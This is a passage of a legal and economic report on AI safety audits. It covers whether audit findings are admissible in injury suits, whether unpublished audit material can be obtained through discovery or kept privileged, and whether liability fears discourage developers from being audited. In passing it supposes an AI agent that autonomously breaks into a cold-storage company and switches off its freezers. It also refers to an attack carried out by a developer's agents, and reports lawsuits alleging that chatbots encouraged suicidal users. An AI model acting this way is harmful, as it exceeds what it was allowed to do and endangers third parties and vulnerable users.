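| Way in | What the rule requires | Would it work for an audit report? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The claimant uses the report only to show what the developer had been told | Yes, if the developer received it before the injury |
| Opposing party's statement | The developer made the statement or adopted it as true | Yes for the summary the developer writes; for the auditor's text, only if the developer endorsed it |
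| Business record | Someone with knowledge made the record at about the time of the events, as a regular part of the business | Uncertain, because the auditor may be describing old events or repeating what employees said |
| Public record | A public office reached the findings in an authorised investigation | No for a private auditor, but probably yes for a state agency's own findings |
| Expert evidence | Experts in the field would reasonably rely on such a report | Probably, though the expert usually can't just read it to the jury |

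The developer's summary may be the most useful document for a claimant, because the company can hardly object to having its own words used against it. The developer can't, however, use the summary to prove that its safety practices were good.

The public-records exception probably doesn't cover the audit report, even though Illinois requires the audit and receives a copy. The auditor isn't a public office, and sending a private report to the state doesn't make it an official finding. If the attorney general investigated and reached the same conclusion, the claimant would have a stronger case for admission.

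The claimant could also call a specialist in AI testing to read the audit, examine the model and tell the jury that the omission was dangerous. The specialist has to form an independent opinion, and California's courts are strict about experts who present someone else's account of disputed facts as true. The claimant can also question the auditor under oath. The Illinois report must list the people who worked on the audit, so the claimant will know whom to question.

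A judge may exclude an otherwise admissible report if it would mislead the jury more than it would help. Jurors who hear that an auditor found "non-compliance" may think the auditor has already decided the case, although the auditor never considered who was hurt or why. That risk is a good reason to explain the audit's limits to the jury, but it seldom justifies excluding a finding that bears directly on the injury.

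### Can the claimant use a later fix?

A developer that receives a bad report will usually fix something, and the claimant will want to present the fix as an admission. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the claimant can't use that measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies don't leave a hazard in place for fear that fixing it will be used against them in court.

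Rule 407 applies only if the injury came before the safeguard. If the injury happens in February, the audit arrives in March and the developer adds a safeguard in April, the rule excludes evidence of the safeguard. If the injury instead happens in June, the rule doesn't apply. The claimant could then argue that the developer should have acted sooner or done more, while the developer could cite the safeguard as evidence of care.

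The rule against using later repairs to prove fault has limits. If the developer claims that it had no practical way to run a test before launch, the claimant can show that it later ran the test in four days. The rule also doesn't cover a failure to make repairs, so a claimant can tell the jury that the developer ignored a recommendation. Federal courts have generally treated an investigation after an accident as separate from the repairs that follow it, so the audit report may be admissible even where the fix is not.

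California's state courts protect developers less than federal courts do. They also exclude evidence of later repairs in negligence claims, but the state's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that this rule does not apply to strict product liability claims. A family suing OpenAI in state court in San Francisco might therefore be able to use a post-audit fix to prove a design defect, which they could not do in federal court. This gives claimants a reason to plead strict liability and stay in state court.

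### One skipped test, two claimants

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for the ability to carry out a cyberattack on its own. In March 2028 it releases a model without running the test. On 1 September its auditor reports this as a material deviation and adds that managers wanted to meet a launch date. The developer publishes the finding a month later and leaves the model on sale.

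In November an agent running on the model hacks into a cold-storage company without any human directing it and switches off the freezers, spoiling $4 million of food. That month a man also dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot built on the same model. The cold-storage company and the man's family both sue and offer the audit report as evidence.

| Issue | Cold-storage company | Family |
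| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | The developer's framework treats AI-run attacks as a foreseeable danger to outsiders | The man was the developer's customer, so the family doesn't need the audit |
| Breach or defect | The skipped test is direct evidence of carelessness | The finding concerns a different danger |
| Causation | The test might have led the developer to restrict the model | A cyber test would not have changed the conversations |
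| Knowledge | From 1 September the developer knew it was selling a model it had not tested for this danger | The report contains nothing about users in distress |
| Damage | Spoiled goods are property damage | A death clearly qualifies |

Even with the finding, the cold-storage company has to convince a jury that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have responded, and that its response would have stopped this attack. Suppose the first step has an 80% chance, the second has an 80% chance if the first happened, and the third has a 70% chance if both did. The chance of all three is then about 45%, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard even though each step is likely.

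If the auditor ran the missing test and the model failed it, the first step becomes close to certain and the overall chance rises to 56%, just enough to win. Juries don't multiply percentages like this, but lawyers on both sides will argue over the same steps. A finding that the model failed the test therefore helps a claimant much more than a finding that the test was missing.

If a criminal directed the agent, the developer could also argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. That argument usually fails when the precaution was meant to prevent that kind of crime. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators who fail to provide adequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties, and they want AI companies to bear similar responsibility. Their proposal goes further than current law, because special statutes govern nuclear accidents.

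If the company also proved conscious disregard, punitive damages could far exceed the Illinois fine. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. An award of nine times the $4 million loss could be $36 million.

The family could argue that the skipped cyber test shows a habit of putting launch dates ahead of safety. A judge might exclude the finding because the jury could use it to punish the developer for a different failure. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages can't be based on dissimilar conduct that did not harm the claimant. The family would do better with the man's chat logs, any internal alerts about his messages, and tests of how the model responds to people in crisis. An auditor following the broader approach that Brundage and colleagues recommend could have examined the safeguards for people in crisis,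 but the Illinois Act doesn't require it.

### The injury suits so far

Most of the real injury suits resemble the family's case. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a Lebanese family's claim that ChatGPT persuaded their 15-year-old son that someone of his character was bound to suffer. None of the coordinated suits appears to have reached a verdict.

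The best-known is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 filed that August. Edelson PC's amended complaint contains a lot of safety evidence, nearly all of it from OpenAI and its current or former staff:

- OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch forward and squeezed months of safety testing into one week, according to press reports.
- In 2024 and 2025 it replaced a rule that ChatGPT must refuse to discuss self-harm with instructions to keep the conversation going.
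- Its systems flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm, but no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents.
- On the day the family sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

The family's lawyers also found evidence in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. GPT-4o handled 100% of single prompts about self-harm instructions correctly in OpenAI's tests, but its score fell to 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely with single prompts before launch, which the company may dispute. This evidence is more useful to the family than any finding about cyber tests because it concerns the same kind of failure that they blame for the death.

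The complaint's main safety allegations do not rest on an outside audit. An auditor who checked the test records could have strengthened the weakest one, the claim that OpenAI compressed its testing. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required outside auditors for high-risk systems. This allegation may not help the family, because the framework covers catastrophic risks and GPT-4o may not have counted as high-risk.

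The Raines' lawyers describe OpenAI's later parental controls as superficial and stress that the company has not restored its old refusal rule. This is a sensible way to address later fixes in a complaint, since Rule 407 and its California equivalent don't stop a claimant from criticizing a company for fixes it failed to make.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service offering conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of her claims proceed. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reported that the claims against Google could go ahead too. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, says this was because Google was alleged to have given Character.AI significant help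 and to have known about the dangers. Those allegations concern what the companies themselves knew, not what an auditor concluded. The parties agreed in January 2026 to settle, so no jury tested the evidence.

People who never used the chatbot are also suing, which makes their position more like the cold-storage company's. One of the state suits against OpenAI concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after using ChatGPT. His estate is suing separately in federal court over his suicide. A judge refused in April 2026 to pause the estate's case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). That ruling concerned only which court should hear the case. The same day, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of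 Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported that the man's former girlfriend had sued only the week before. A claimant who can point to a continuing danger may therefore get a protective order long before anyone proves negligence.

So far, no injury suit against an AI developer appears to depend on an outside safety audit, including the suits filed in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints, five of them from private claimants. The other eight, brought by states, cite whistleblowers and OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face attack.

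### The developer's defence

Developers can also use audits as evidence that they took reasonable care, and a report of substantial compliance would be particularly useful against a claim for punitive damages. However, courts generally treat compliance with a safety law as relevant but not conclusive, because the law may set only a minimum. Illinois audits concern catastrophic risk, so a clean report would help in the cold-storage case but would prove very little about how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager.

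Defendants also blame the user. In *Raine*, OpenAI argued that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In California, a user's share of the fault normally reduces the damages rather than defeating the claim. A jury might also decide that a company should expect some distressed teenagers to misuse a product that millions of teenagers have. An audit finding that a safeguard was easy to get around would help the family show that the misuse was foreseeable.

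In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are good evidence that the safeguards often worked, but the claimants can also argue that so many refusals to one user show the system had detected a problem. OpenAI argues that it had no duty to tell the police. It made a similar argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University and added that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A published finding that the company routinely failed to review such warning signs would weaken the argument that it could not have known, but it would not create a duty to warn.

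Another defence is that a chatbot's words are speech, which the First Amendment protects. Character Technologies compared Garcia's suit to earlier failed suits over music, films and video games, according to a court filing quoted in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). It also argued that its app was a service, not a product, and that it owed no legal duty. Judge Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's outputs were speech at that stage, which left the company free to raise the point again. The Tech Justice Law Project's summary therefore overstates the ruling when it says that the outputs are not protected speech. She treated the app as a product only to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

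Audit findings fit that distinction well, because a claim that a developer skipped a promised test or left a faulty safeguard in place concerns the company's conduct more than the content of any message. The speech defence is even weaker in the cold-storage case, because the agent's commands switched off real freezers.

Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for publishing information that others provide. Social media companies have had limited success with it in California. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees hundreds of suits in Los Angeles, ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not "products" but let negligence claims over their design proceed. When Meta raised Section 230 again, she referred it back to that decision (Kuhl, 2026, *Minute Order*). In an earlier ruling, she let the claimants' experts testify,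 reasoning that Section 230 does not apply if claimants do not try to hold a company liable for allowing harmful content to exist (Mekelburg, *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*).

Kuhl's rulings don't bind other courts. Users write most of the harmful posts on social media platforms, while a chatbot generates its own replies, so an AI developer has a weaker argument that the information came from someone else. Her view that platforms aren't products may be more useful to developers. If other judges extend it to chatbots, claimants won't be able to rely on strict liability and will have to prove carelessness. Evidence that a developer skipped a relevant safety test would then matter more.

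## Can the unpublished parts of an audit be forced into court?

Someone who sues a developer can often obtain the parts of an audit report that the developer redacted. Federal courts let each side demand any document that is relevant, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged, and most state courts have similar rules. Withholding a document from the public doesn't make it privileged. No court appears to have ruled on whether a claimant can obtain an AI safety audit, so this section relies on the text of SB 315, the general rules of evidence, and cases about data breaches, financial audits and social media.

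The Illinois General Assembly exempted the state's copies of audit material from public-records requests, but it did not add a privilege or a bar on discovery. The Act even helps claimants, because the developer has to keep the full report for years and describe each redaction, so a claimant's lawyer can learn what to ask for.

A non-disclosure agreement between the developer and the evaluator doesn't block discovery either. A court can still order one or both of them to produce documents.

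Relevance is a more serious limit. In the earlier example of the skipped cyber test, the cold-storage company could demand the redacted pages about that test. The family suing over a suicide would have a much weaker claim to them.

### What can a developer refuse to hand over?

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer when the client's main purpose is to get legal advice. It can also cover communications with an outside specialist whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. It does not protect the underlying facts. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that the team skipped a test, the company can keep the conversation secret, but the engineer must still answer under oath if a claimant asks whether the team ran the test.

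The Sedona Conference, a legal research group, applies this test of predominant purpose to outside security audits in *Privilege and Protection in Cybersecurity* (2019). Audits often fail the test because companies commission them to find faults or reassure other people. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Protect Privilege for Data Breach Forensic Reports* describes a January 2021 ruling in which a federal court in Washington ordered a law firm to disclose a data breach report that experts had prepared for its outside defence lawyers. The firm had shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI, and the report included advice on improving security.

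The work-product rule protects documents that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. A court can still order disclosure of the factual parts if the claimant has a substantial need for them and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. This exception could apply to an audit of an AI model that the developer has since withdrawn, because the claimant can't repeat the tests.

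A few courts have recognised a privilege for self-critical analysis. In 1970 a federal court used it to protect a hospital's internal review of a patient's death. A company claiming the privilege generally has to show that it was examining its own conduct, that the public benefits from such reviews, that disclosure would discourage them, and that it expected the review to be confidential and kept it so. In 1992 a federal appeals court refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews, saying that companies already have good reasons to prevent accidents. A California appeals court rejected the privilege altogether in 1996 because only the state legislature can create privileges. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to succeed in claiming it in the San Francisco injury suits.

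In 1993, Oregon passed the first state law creating a privilege for environmental audits, and more than a dozen states followed, including Illinois. These laws typically let a company withhold a voluntary internal audit of its compliance with environmental rules. They usually make exceptions for fraud, for violations the company doesn't fix promptly, and for information that another law requires it to collect or report. Illinois legislators could have used their state's environmental law as a model, but they did not include an audit privilege in SB 315. Even a privilege copied from that law would probably not cover the SB 315 audit, because that audit is compulsory.

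Trade secrets rarely justify withholding a relevant document completely. Judges usually issue a protective order, which limits who can read the document and what they can do with it. In patent cases, Charnock and colleagues write, the other side reads source code on a secured computer, takes no copies and has every inspection logged. A judge could impose similar terms for a developer's training methods. California's qualified trade-secret privilege can still prevent disclosure. In 1992 an appeals court there refused to make a tyre company reveal a rubber formula because the claimants had not shown that they needed it to prove their case.

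### The Capital One breach report

In March 2019 a hacker stole data from the bank Capital One on about 100 million people in the US and 6 million in Canada. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate incidents and write a report if necessary. It paid Mandiant from a fund for "business critical" expenses.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on 20 July 2019. Four days later, the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a letter covering the same services on the same payment terms as before. The main difference was that Mandiant would work under the lawyers' direction and send its report to them.

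Mandiant finished the report on 4 September. It went first to Debevoise and later to Capital One's legal department, its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant. Capital One paid for the work from Mandiant's existing retainer and then from the bank's own cybersecurity budget, and later relabelled the budget payments as legal expenses.

Customers sued Capital One and asked for Mandiant's report. Capital One argued that the work-product rule protected the report, so the bank had to show that litigation was a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report and that Mandiant would not have written essentially the same report otherwise. Nobody disputed the first point, but a magistrate judge decided in May 2020 that Capital One had not shown the second. District Judge Anthony Trenga agreed in June.

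Trenga relied heavily on the two contracts, which described identical services. He also treated the report's wide distribution as evidence that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons. Capital One had to give the report to the claimants under a protective order, but this didn't make it public. The same court's *Pretrial Order # 12* records that the claimants asked to seal parts of two paragraphs of their own complaint because Capital One had marked the material confidential.

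According to Hogan Lovells' *Cyber investigations and privilege*, the magistrate's ruling did not require Capital One to produce "related materials" at that stage. He later let the bank withhold a separate report by the accounting firm PwC, even though the bank had shared it with regulators, its auditor and more than 150 employees. Akin Gump's *Protecting Privilege* explains that the board and general counsel had hired PwC directly, after at least 60 lawsuits had begun, to advise on the directors' duties and the bank's legal strategy. The reason for commissioning a report can therefore matter more than the number of people who read it when a court decides whether it must be produced.

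Capital One eventually settled. Court records on Justia's *In Re Capital One Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* page show that the claimants' lawyers received $53.2 million in fees, or 28% of the settlement fund, which implies a fund of $190 million. The records don't show how much the Mandiant report contributed to the settlement.

### How companies responded

Capital One had warned that the ruling would push companies to hire investigators who didn't know their systems. Trenga replied that they could use different firms, different contracts or separate teams. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm’s Incident Response Report* (2020) suggests that companies write a new, specific contract after each breach, limit who reads the report, and consider whether they need a report at all. Lawfare's *What’s Good for Litigation Isn’t Necessarily Good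 for Cybersecurity* lists similar advice from another firm, including separating recommendations from findings.

Many lawyers seem to have followed this advice. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. It found that lawyers increasingly told investigators not to write a final report. Lawyers also often stopped investigators from recommending improvements, restricted their contact with the company's staff, and refused to give insurers or regulators anything in writing. The interviews can't separate the effect of Capital One from that of similar rulings, but they show that companies can avoid disclosure by writing less down.

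### What this means for AI audits

An Illinois audit report would almost certainly fail the test that Capital One failed. State law requires the report every year and specifies what it must contain, so it would exist in the same form even if nobody sued. Having the developer's law firm hire the auditor wouldn't change that.

The Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *United States v. Arthur Young* also suggests that courts can demand an auditor's unpublished papers. The tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's working papers on a client's tax liabilities, and the Court refused to create a special work-product protection for them because an auditor who certifies public reports owes a duty to the public as well as to the client. An AI auditor who signs a report for publication is in a similar position. An accounting firm hired for the audit might have one more argument, since an Illinois statute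 lets certified public accountants refuse to disclose information they obtained in confidence, but METR and most other AI evaluators are not accounting firms.

A voluntary embedded assessment is also unlikely to be protected if the developer announces it to reassure the public. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* describes a 2025 Australian ruling that required the health insurer Medibank to disclose reports on a data breach. Medibank had publicly promised an external review, which made it harder to argue that it had commissioned the reports mainly to get legal advice.

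The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a closer case. OpenAI could reasonably have expected lawsuits when it invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. But it also wanted a public account of what its agents had done, and the evaluators published one, so litigation was probably not the main reason for their work.

The table applies these rules to documents that a claimant might want from either kind of audit.

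| Document | Could a relevant claimant get it? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redacted passages of the final report | Probably, under a protective order | The developer commissioned the report for compliance or assurance |
| Test logs and records of agents' activity | Probably | The developer keeps them in the ordinary course of business |
| Auditor's drafts and interview notes | Often, if they add something important | No general privilege covers them |
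| The developer's request for legal advice about the report | Usually not | Attorney-client privilege |
| A separate review by experts whom lawyers hire after an injury | Probably not | Litigation is the reason for the work |

Developers could legitimately respond by running two reviews, a public one by an evaluator and a private one for their lawyers. One review can't easily serve both purposes, because if the lawyers direct the work and control who sees it, the evaluator loses the editorial control that makes an assessment credible.

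If a developer tells a jury that an audit proves it took reasonable care, a judge will probably let the claimant see the rest of that audit, including any bad findings the developer kept private.

### Can claimants go to the evaluator instead?

A claimant can subpoena the evaluator even if it isn't part of the lawsuit. In the Capital One case, claimants sent 11 subpoenas to firms that had worked on the bank's security, investigated the breach or analysed the stolen data. One went to TrustedSec, which had tested the bank's defences. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Hausauer et al v. TrustedSec, LLC* (2020) describes what happened in unusual detail.

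TrustedSec handed over all its reports for Capital One, its emails with the bank, and the internal emails and chat messages that matched the claimants' search terms. The 9,060 pages included files that TrustedSec had deleted at Capital One's request, as its contract required, and later recovered. The search took staff about 63 hours and cost $18,900, not counting legal fees.

The claimants then asked for broader searches, using terms that mostly left out Capital One's name. Judge Pamela Barker refused, because a court has to weigh the value of the documents against the burden on a firm that isn't being sued. She also refused to make the claimants pay TrustedSec's legal fees. A small nonprofit evaluator could face the same costs repeatedly if several groups of claimants sued different developers it had assessed.

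Evaluators should therefore assume that a claimant may read their internal messages. An evaluator who writes to a colleague "this monitor is useless" and then publishes "we identified opportunities for improvement" has created evidence against the developer and damaged their own credibility.

Some evaluators may be able to keep their interview notes out of court. In 1998 a federal appeals court refused to make two business professors give Microsoft their recorded interviews with staff at Netscape, a rival software company. The court compared the professors to journalists and noted that Microsoft could question the staff directly. METR could make a similar argument about interviews for a public report, but would find it harder to protect notes from an audit the developer was paying for. Not every court recognises a researcher's privilege to withhold such material.

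Charnock and colleagues want contracts to require evaluators to notify the developer of any legal demand for documents, where the law allows, and to seek protective orders. Notice matters most when the developer isn't a party to the case, for example when someone sues a business that used the developer's model. The developer may not otherwise learn of the subpoena in time to object. Charnock and colleagues also suggest placing evaluators' notes in escrow. This would reduce leaks but wouldn't necessarily defeat a subpoena, because courts can order people to produce documents they control even if someone else stores them.

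If a developer restricts note-taking, as SB 315 allows, the auditor will have less to hand over, but a claimant could still demand the original records from the developer. Once a lawsuit is likely, the developer must preserve relevant evidence, even if a contract calls for deletion.

Material covered by a protective order can still become public when someone files it in court. In the TrustedSec dispute, Judge Barker refused to seal the claimants' exhibits because they had not explained why each document should be secret. She allowed some sealing after they gave more reasons.

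Evaluators can also be sued. A contractual safe harbour protects them from claims by the developer but not from claims by injured third parties, and the Illinois Act gives auditors no immunity. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, whose seal of approval she had relied on. An evaluator that carelessly tells the public a model is safe takes a similar risk. The risk is much lower for an evaluator that reports which tests it ran and what it could not check.

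### Meta's research became evidence

Claimants in the social media suits against Meta have used the company's own safety research against it. Court filings that became public in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The claimants accuse Meta of burying the result. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed.

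Involving lawyers doesn't guarantee secrecy. In October 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia ruled that Meta could not rely on attorney-client privilege for certain messages about its research on teenagers. The District's lawyers said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or remove findings. The judge applied the crime-fraud exception, which ends the privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime or fraud. An AI developer that asked its lawyers to help conceal an evaluator's finding would also risk losing the privilege.

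Juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta on 24 and 25 March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles jury also found YouTube liable. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported that a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles jury's $6 million verdict. Meta is challenging the jury's conclusion that it built its platforms to get young people hooked and disregarded their welfare (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*).

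Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, estimated possible damages of up to $1 trillion in a trial that began in August. On 26 August, The Guardian's *Meta settles major US trial over teen social media addiction* (2026) reported that Meta had settled for up to $17 billion and promised further protections for teenagers. The internal research was only part of the evidence against Meta, and a settlement doesn't reveal which documents worried the company most.

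### Should AI audits have their own privilege?

The best argument for a new privilege is that audits work better when people write honestly. Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues show that fear of disclosure can leave a company without a written account of what went wrong or how to fix it. A privilege might also be fairer to developers that volunteer for assessments. Charnock and colleagues worry that these developers take on a legal risk that companies refusing outside scrutiny avoid.

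The argument against a privilege for audits is that injured people need this evidence and often can't get it elsewhere. They can't inspect an unreleased model or see which warnings managers received. A broad privilege would also tempt developers to route damaging information through an auditor so that they could withhold it. The suits against Meta would have been much harder to bring if the company could have kept its research on teenagers secret by calling it an audit.

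The case against a privilege is stronger for SB 315 audits, because a developer that fears lawsuits can't refuse the audit. A privilege might make employees more candid, but protective orders already deal with trade secrets, which are the developer's most legitimate worry.

A narrow privilege for voluntary assessments is easier to defend. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting a company's work in responding to a cyberattack while requiring it to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Congress made a similar compromise for hospitals in 2005. Hospitals can keep certain safety analyses confidential when they share them with approved patient safety organisations, but the other side in a lawsuit can still obtain the patient's original medical records.

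A legal protection for AI audits could cover an evaluator's recommendations and employees' candid opinions about what went wrong. It should leave test results, activity logs and the dates on which managers received warnings open to discovery. The protection should end if the developer uses the audit in its defence or fails to fix a serious fault within a set time.

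## Does the fear of these consequences make developers audit less?

A developer that invites evaluators in may face bad publicity, an investigation and a written record that claimants can demand. It can avoid most of this by refusing evaluation. Charnock and colleagues warn that fewer companies may therefore take part in voluntary assessments, or that participants may offer less access.

No published study appears to measure whether AI developers have turned down audits because they feared these consequences. This section therefore relies on economic theory, an invented numerical example, state bills, and research on environmental audits, hospitals and aviation.

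### The case for not looking

GovAI's *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* notes that a review may help establish negligence if it shows that a company knew about a possible harm and did not respond. A company that has not looked for such harms can still say it didn't know about them.

The brewer Coors became the standard example of this problem. In 1992 it told Colorado regulators that its own study had found far more air pollution from its brewery than anyone had estimated. The state responded with a penalty of more than $1 million and later settled for about $237,000. Other companies argued that Coors would have been better off without the study, and many states passed laws to protect environmental audits.

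AI developers' reactions have been less clear. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it over the Hugging Face attack. Legal trouble evidently didn't stop it from inviting evaluators, but it had already promised to in September and would have looked bad backing out. Apollo's complaint a few weeks later that OpenAI had narrowed its access fits Charnock and colleagues' worry better. But OpenAI disputes the complaint, and a company might also limit access to save staff time or protect trade secrets.

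### Why silence can also be costly

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known argument that companies with good news will disclose it and everyone else will have to follow.

Suppose four developers sell similar models. A buyer who knew how safe each model was would pay $90 million, $80 million, $70 million and $60 million for them. If nobody publishes an audit, the buyer pays the average, $75 million, for each. The two developers with the safest models can get more by publishing. The buyer then offers only $65 million for each of the other two models, so the third developer publishes too. The buyer can now infer that the last model is the least safe, so its developer gets $60 million whether or not it publishes.

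This depends on publication being free. If publishing costs each developer $12 million, the safest developer still publishes, because it ends up with $78 million instead of $75 million. The second safest would get only $68 million by publishing, less than the $70 million average for the three silent developers. So three of the four stay silent, and the buyer can't tell which of them is the least safe.

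The argument also fails if buyers don't know whether the company has anything to hide. A developer that has never had an audit can honestly say it has no results to publish. A secret exit clause has a similar effect because it can hide a bad report.

Buyers also have to notice a developer's silence and care about it. In laboratory experiments by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), when someone withheld a number, people guessed that it was better than it was. Buyers' indifference may be the bigger obstacle for AI, since most of OpenAI's business customers stayed after the Hugging Face attack.

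Mathios (2000) studied salad dressing sales in New York supermarkets before and after the US made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already carried labels before the law, but many fattier ones did not. When the law required labels on all of them, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so shoppers had not fully worked out what the missing labels meant.

A law that requires companies to publish every audit, but does not require audits, could discourage auditing further. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed that when sellers are allowed to keep test results secret, buyers can suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, which pushes the seller to test and publish. If the law makes sellers publish every result, buyers can believe that a silent seller did not test, so not testing becomes a safer choice.

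### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model has a flaw that creates a 2% chance of $1 billion in harm. If the harm happens, claimants have a 20% chance of winning full compensation in court. An audit has a 60% chance of finding the flaw, and fixing it reduces the chance of harm to 0.5%. Publishing the finding raises the claimants' chance of winning to 50% and costs the developer $5 million in lost reputation. The audit and the repair are free.

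| | No audit | Audit finds the flaw | Audit misses the flaw | Average with an audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $5 million | $20 million | $11 million |
| Expected compensation | $4 million | $2.5 million | $4 million | $3.1 million |
| Reputational cost | $0 | $5 million | $0 | $3 million |
| Developer's expected cost | $4 million | $7.5 million | $4 million | $6.1 million |

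The last column is an average of the two audit outcomes, weighted 60% and 40%. The audit prevents $9 million of expected harm but costs the developer an extra $2.1 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs will refuse the audit.

The developer refuses because of reputation, which accounts for all of the extra cost. Its expected compensation payments from lawsuits fall from $4 million to $3.1 million even though claimants are more likely to win, because the repair makes an accident much less likely.

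The developer breaks even when a published finding costs it the same as having no audit. If R is the reputational cost in millions of dollars, then

0.6 × (2.5 + R) + 0.4 × 4 = 4

which gives R = 1.5. The developer will agree to the audit if a bad finding costs it less than $1.5 million in reputation. If publication no longer raised the claimants' chance of winning, expected compensation after a finding would be $1 million instead of $2.5 million, and the break-even reputational cost would rise to $3 million. Legal protection would therefore make the developer more willing to accept an audit, but not willing enough in this example, where the reputational cost is $5 million.

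The result depends on how well the repair works. A finding reduces the developer's legal costs only if the repair brings the chance of harm below 0.8%. If the repair reduced the chance only to 1%, expected compensation after a finding would be $5 million, and the developer would be right to fear lawsuits.

A developer that can't pay for all the harm has even less reason to audit. If it could pay only $300 million before going bankrupt, its expected compensation without an audit would be $1.2 million, and the break-even reputational cost would fall to $450,000.

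The example leaves out some benefits of audits, such as easier access to insurance. Kierans and colleagues expect good safety documentation to reduce a responsible developer's legal exposure, as it does in the example when the repair works. The example also leaves out punitive damages, which could make ignoring a finding much more expensive.

### Environmental audits

About 20 US states have passed laws that protect environmental audits, according to the law firm Adams and Reese's *Scope of Privilege for Environmental Compliance Audits*. Besides audit privileges, some of these laws give companies immunity from penalties for violations they report and fix. The protection is not always reliable. In 2021 a federal court in Texas refused to apply the state's privilege in a case about air pollution.

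A survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures in the late 1990s found no sign that companies audited more in states with these laws, as they should have if fear of exposure were the main thing holding them back. One likely reason is that companies already wanted to find violations before government inspectors did. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, more than 90% of the companies that conducted audits gave this as one of their reasons. AI developers rarely face government inspectors, so they have less of this incentive.

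Research on pollution itself is more favourable to limited legal protection. A study of industries in each state from 1989 to 2003 found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution. Broader immunity increased it, apparently because companies had less reason to prevent violations.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives companies lighter penalties for violations they report themselves, with mixed results. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared these violations with the ones the agency found itself and concluded that companies mostly reported minor ones, such as paperwork failures. According to a research summary published by the EPA, the policy also does not seem to improve compliance rates. Toffel and Short reached a more favourable conclusion, but only about the companies that reported their own violations.

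These results are hard to interpret because companies that audit themselves may already be more careful. In *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, a study of large US companies, Khanna and Widyawati (2011) tried to account for this by modelling the decision to audit together with compliance. Hester (2022) judged that there were still no comprehensive data on whether audit privileges encourage good behaviour or hinder enforcement. The evidence still gives a reason to prefer narrow protection to broad immunity.

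### Hospitals that admit mistakes

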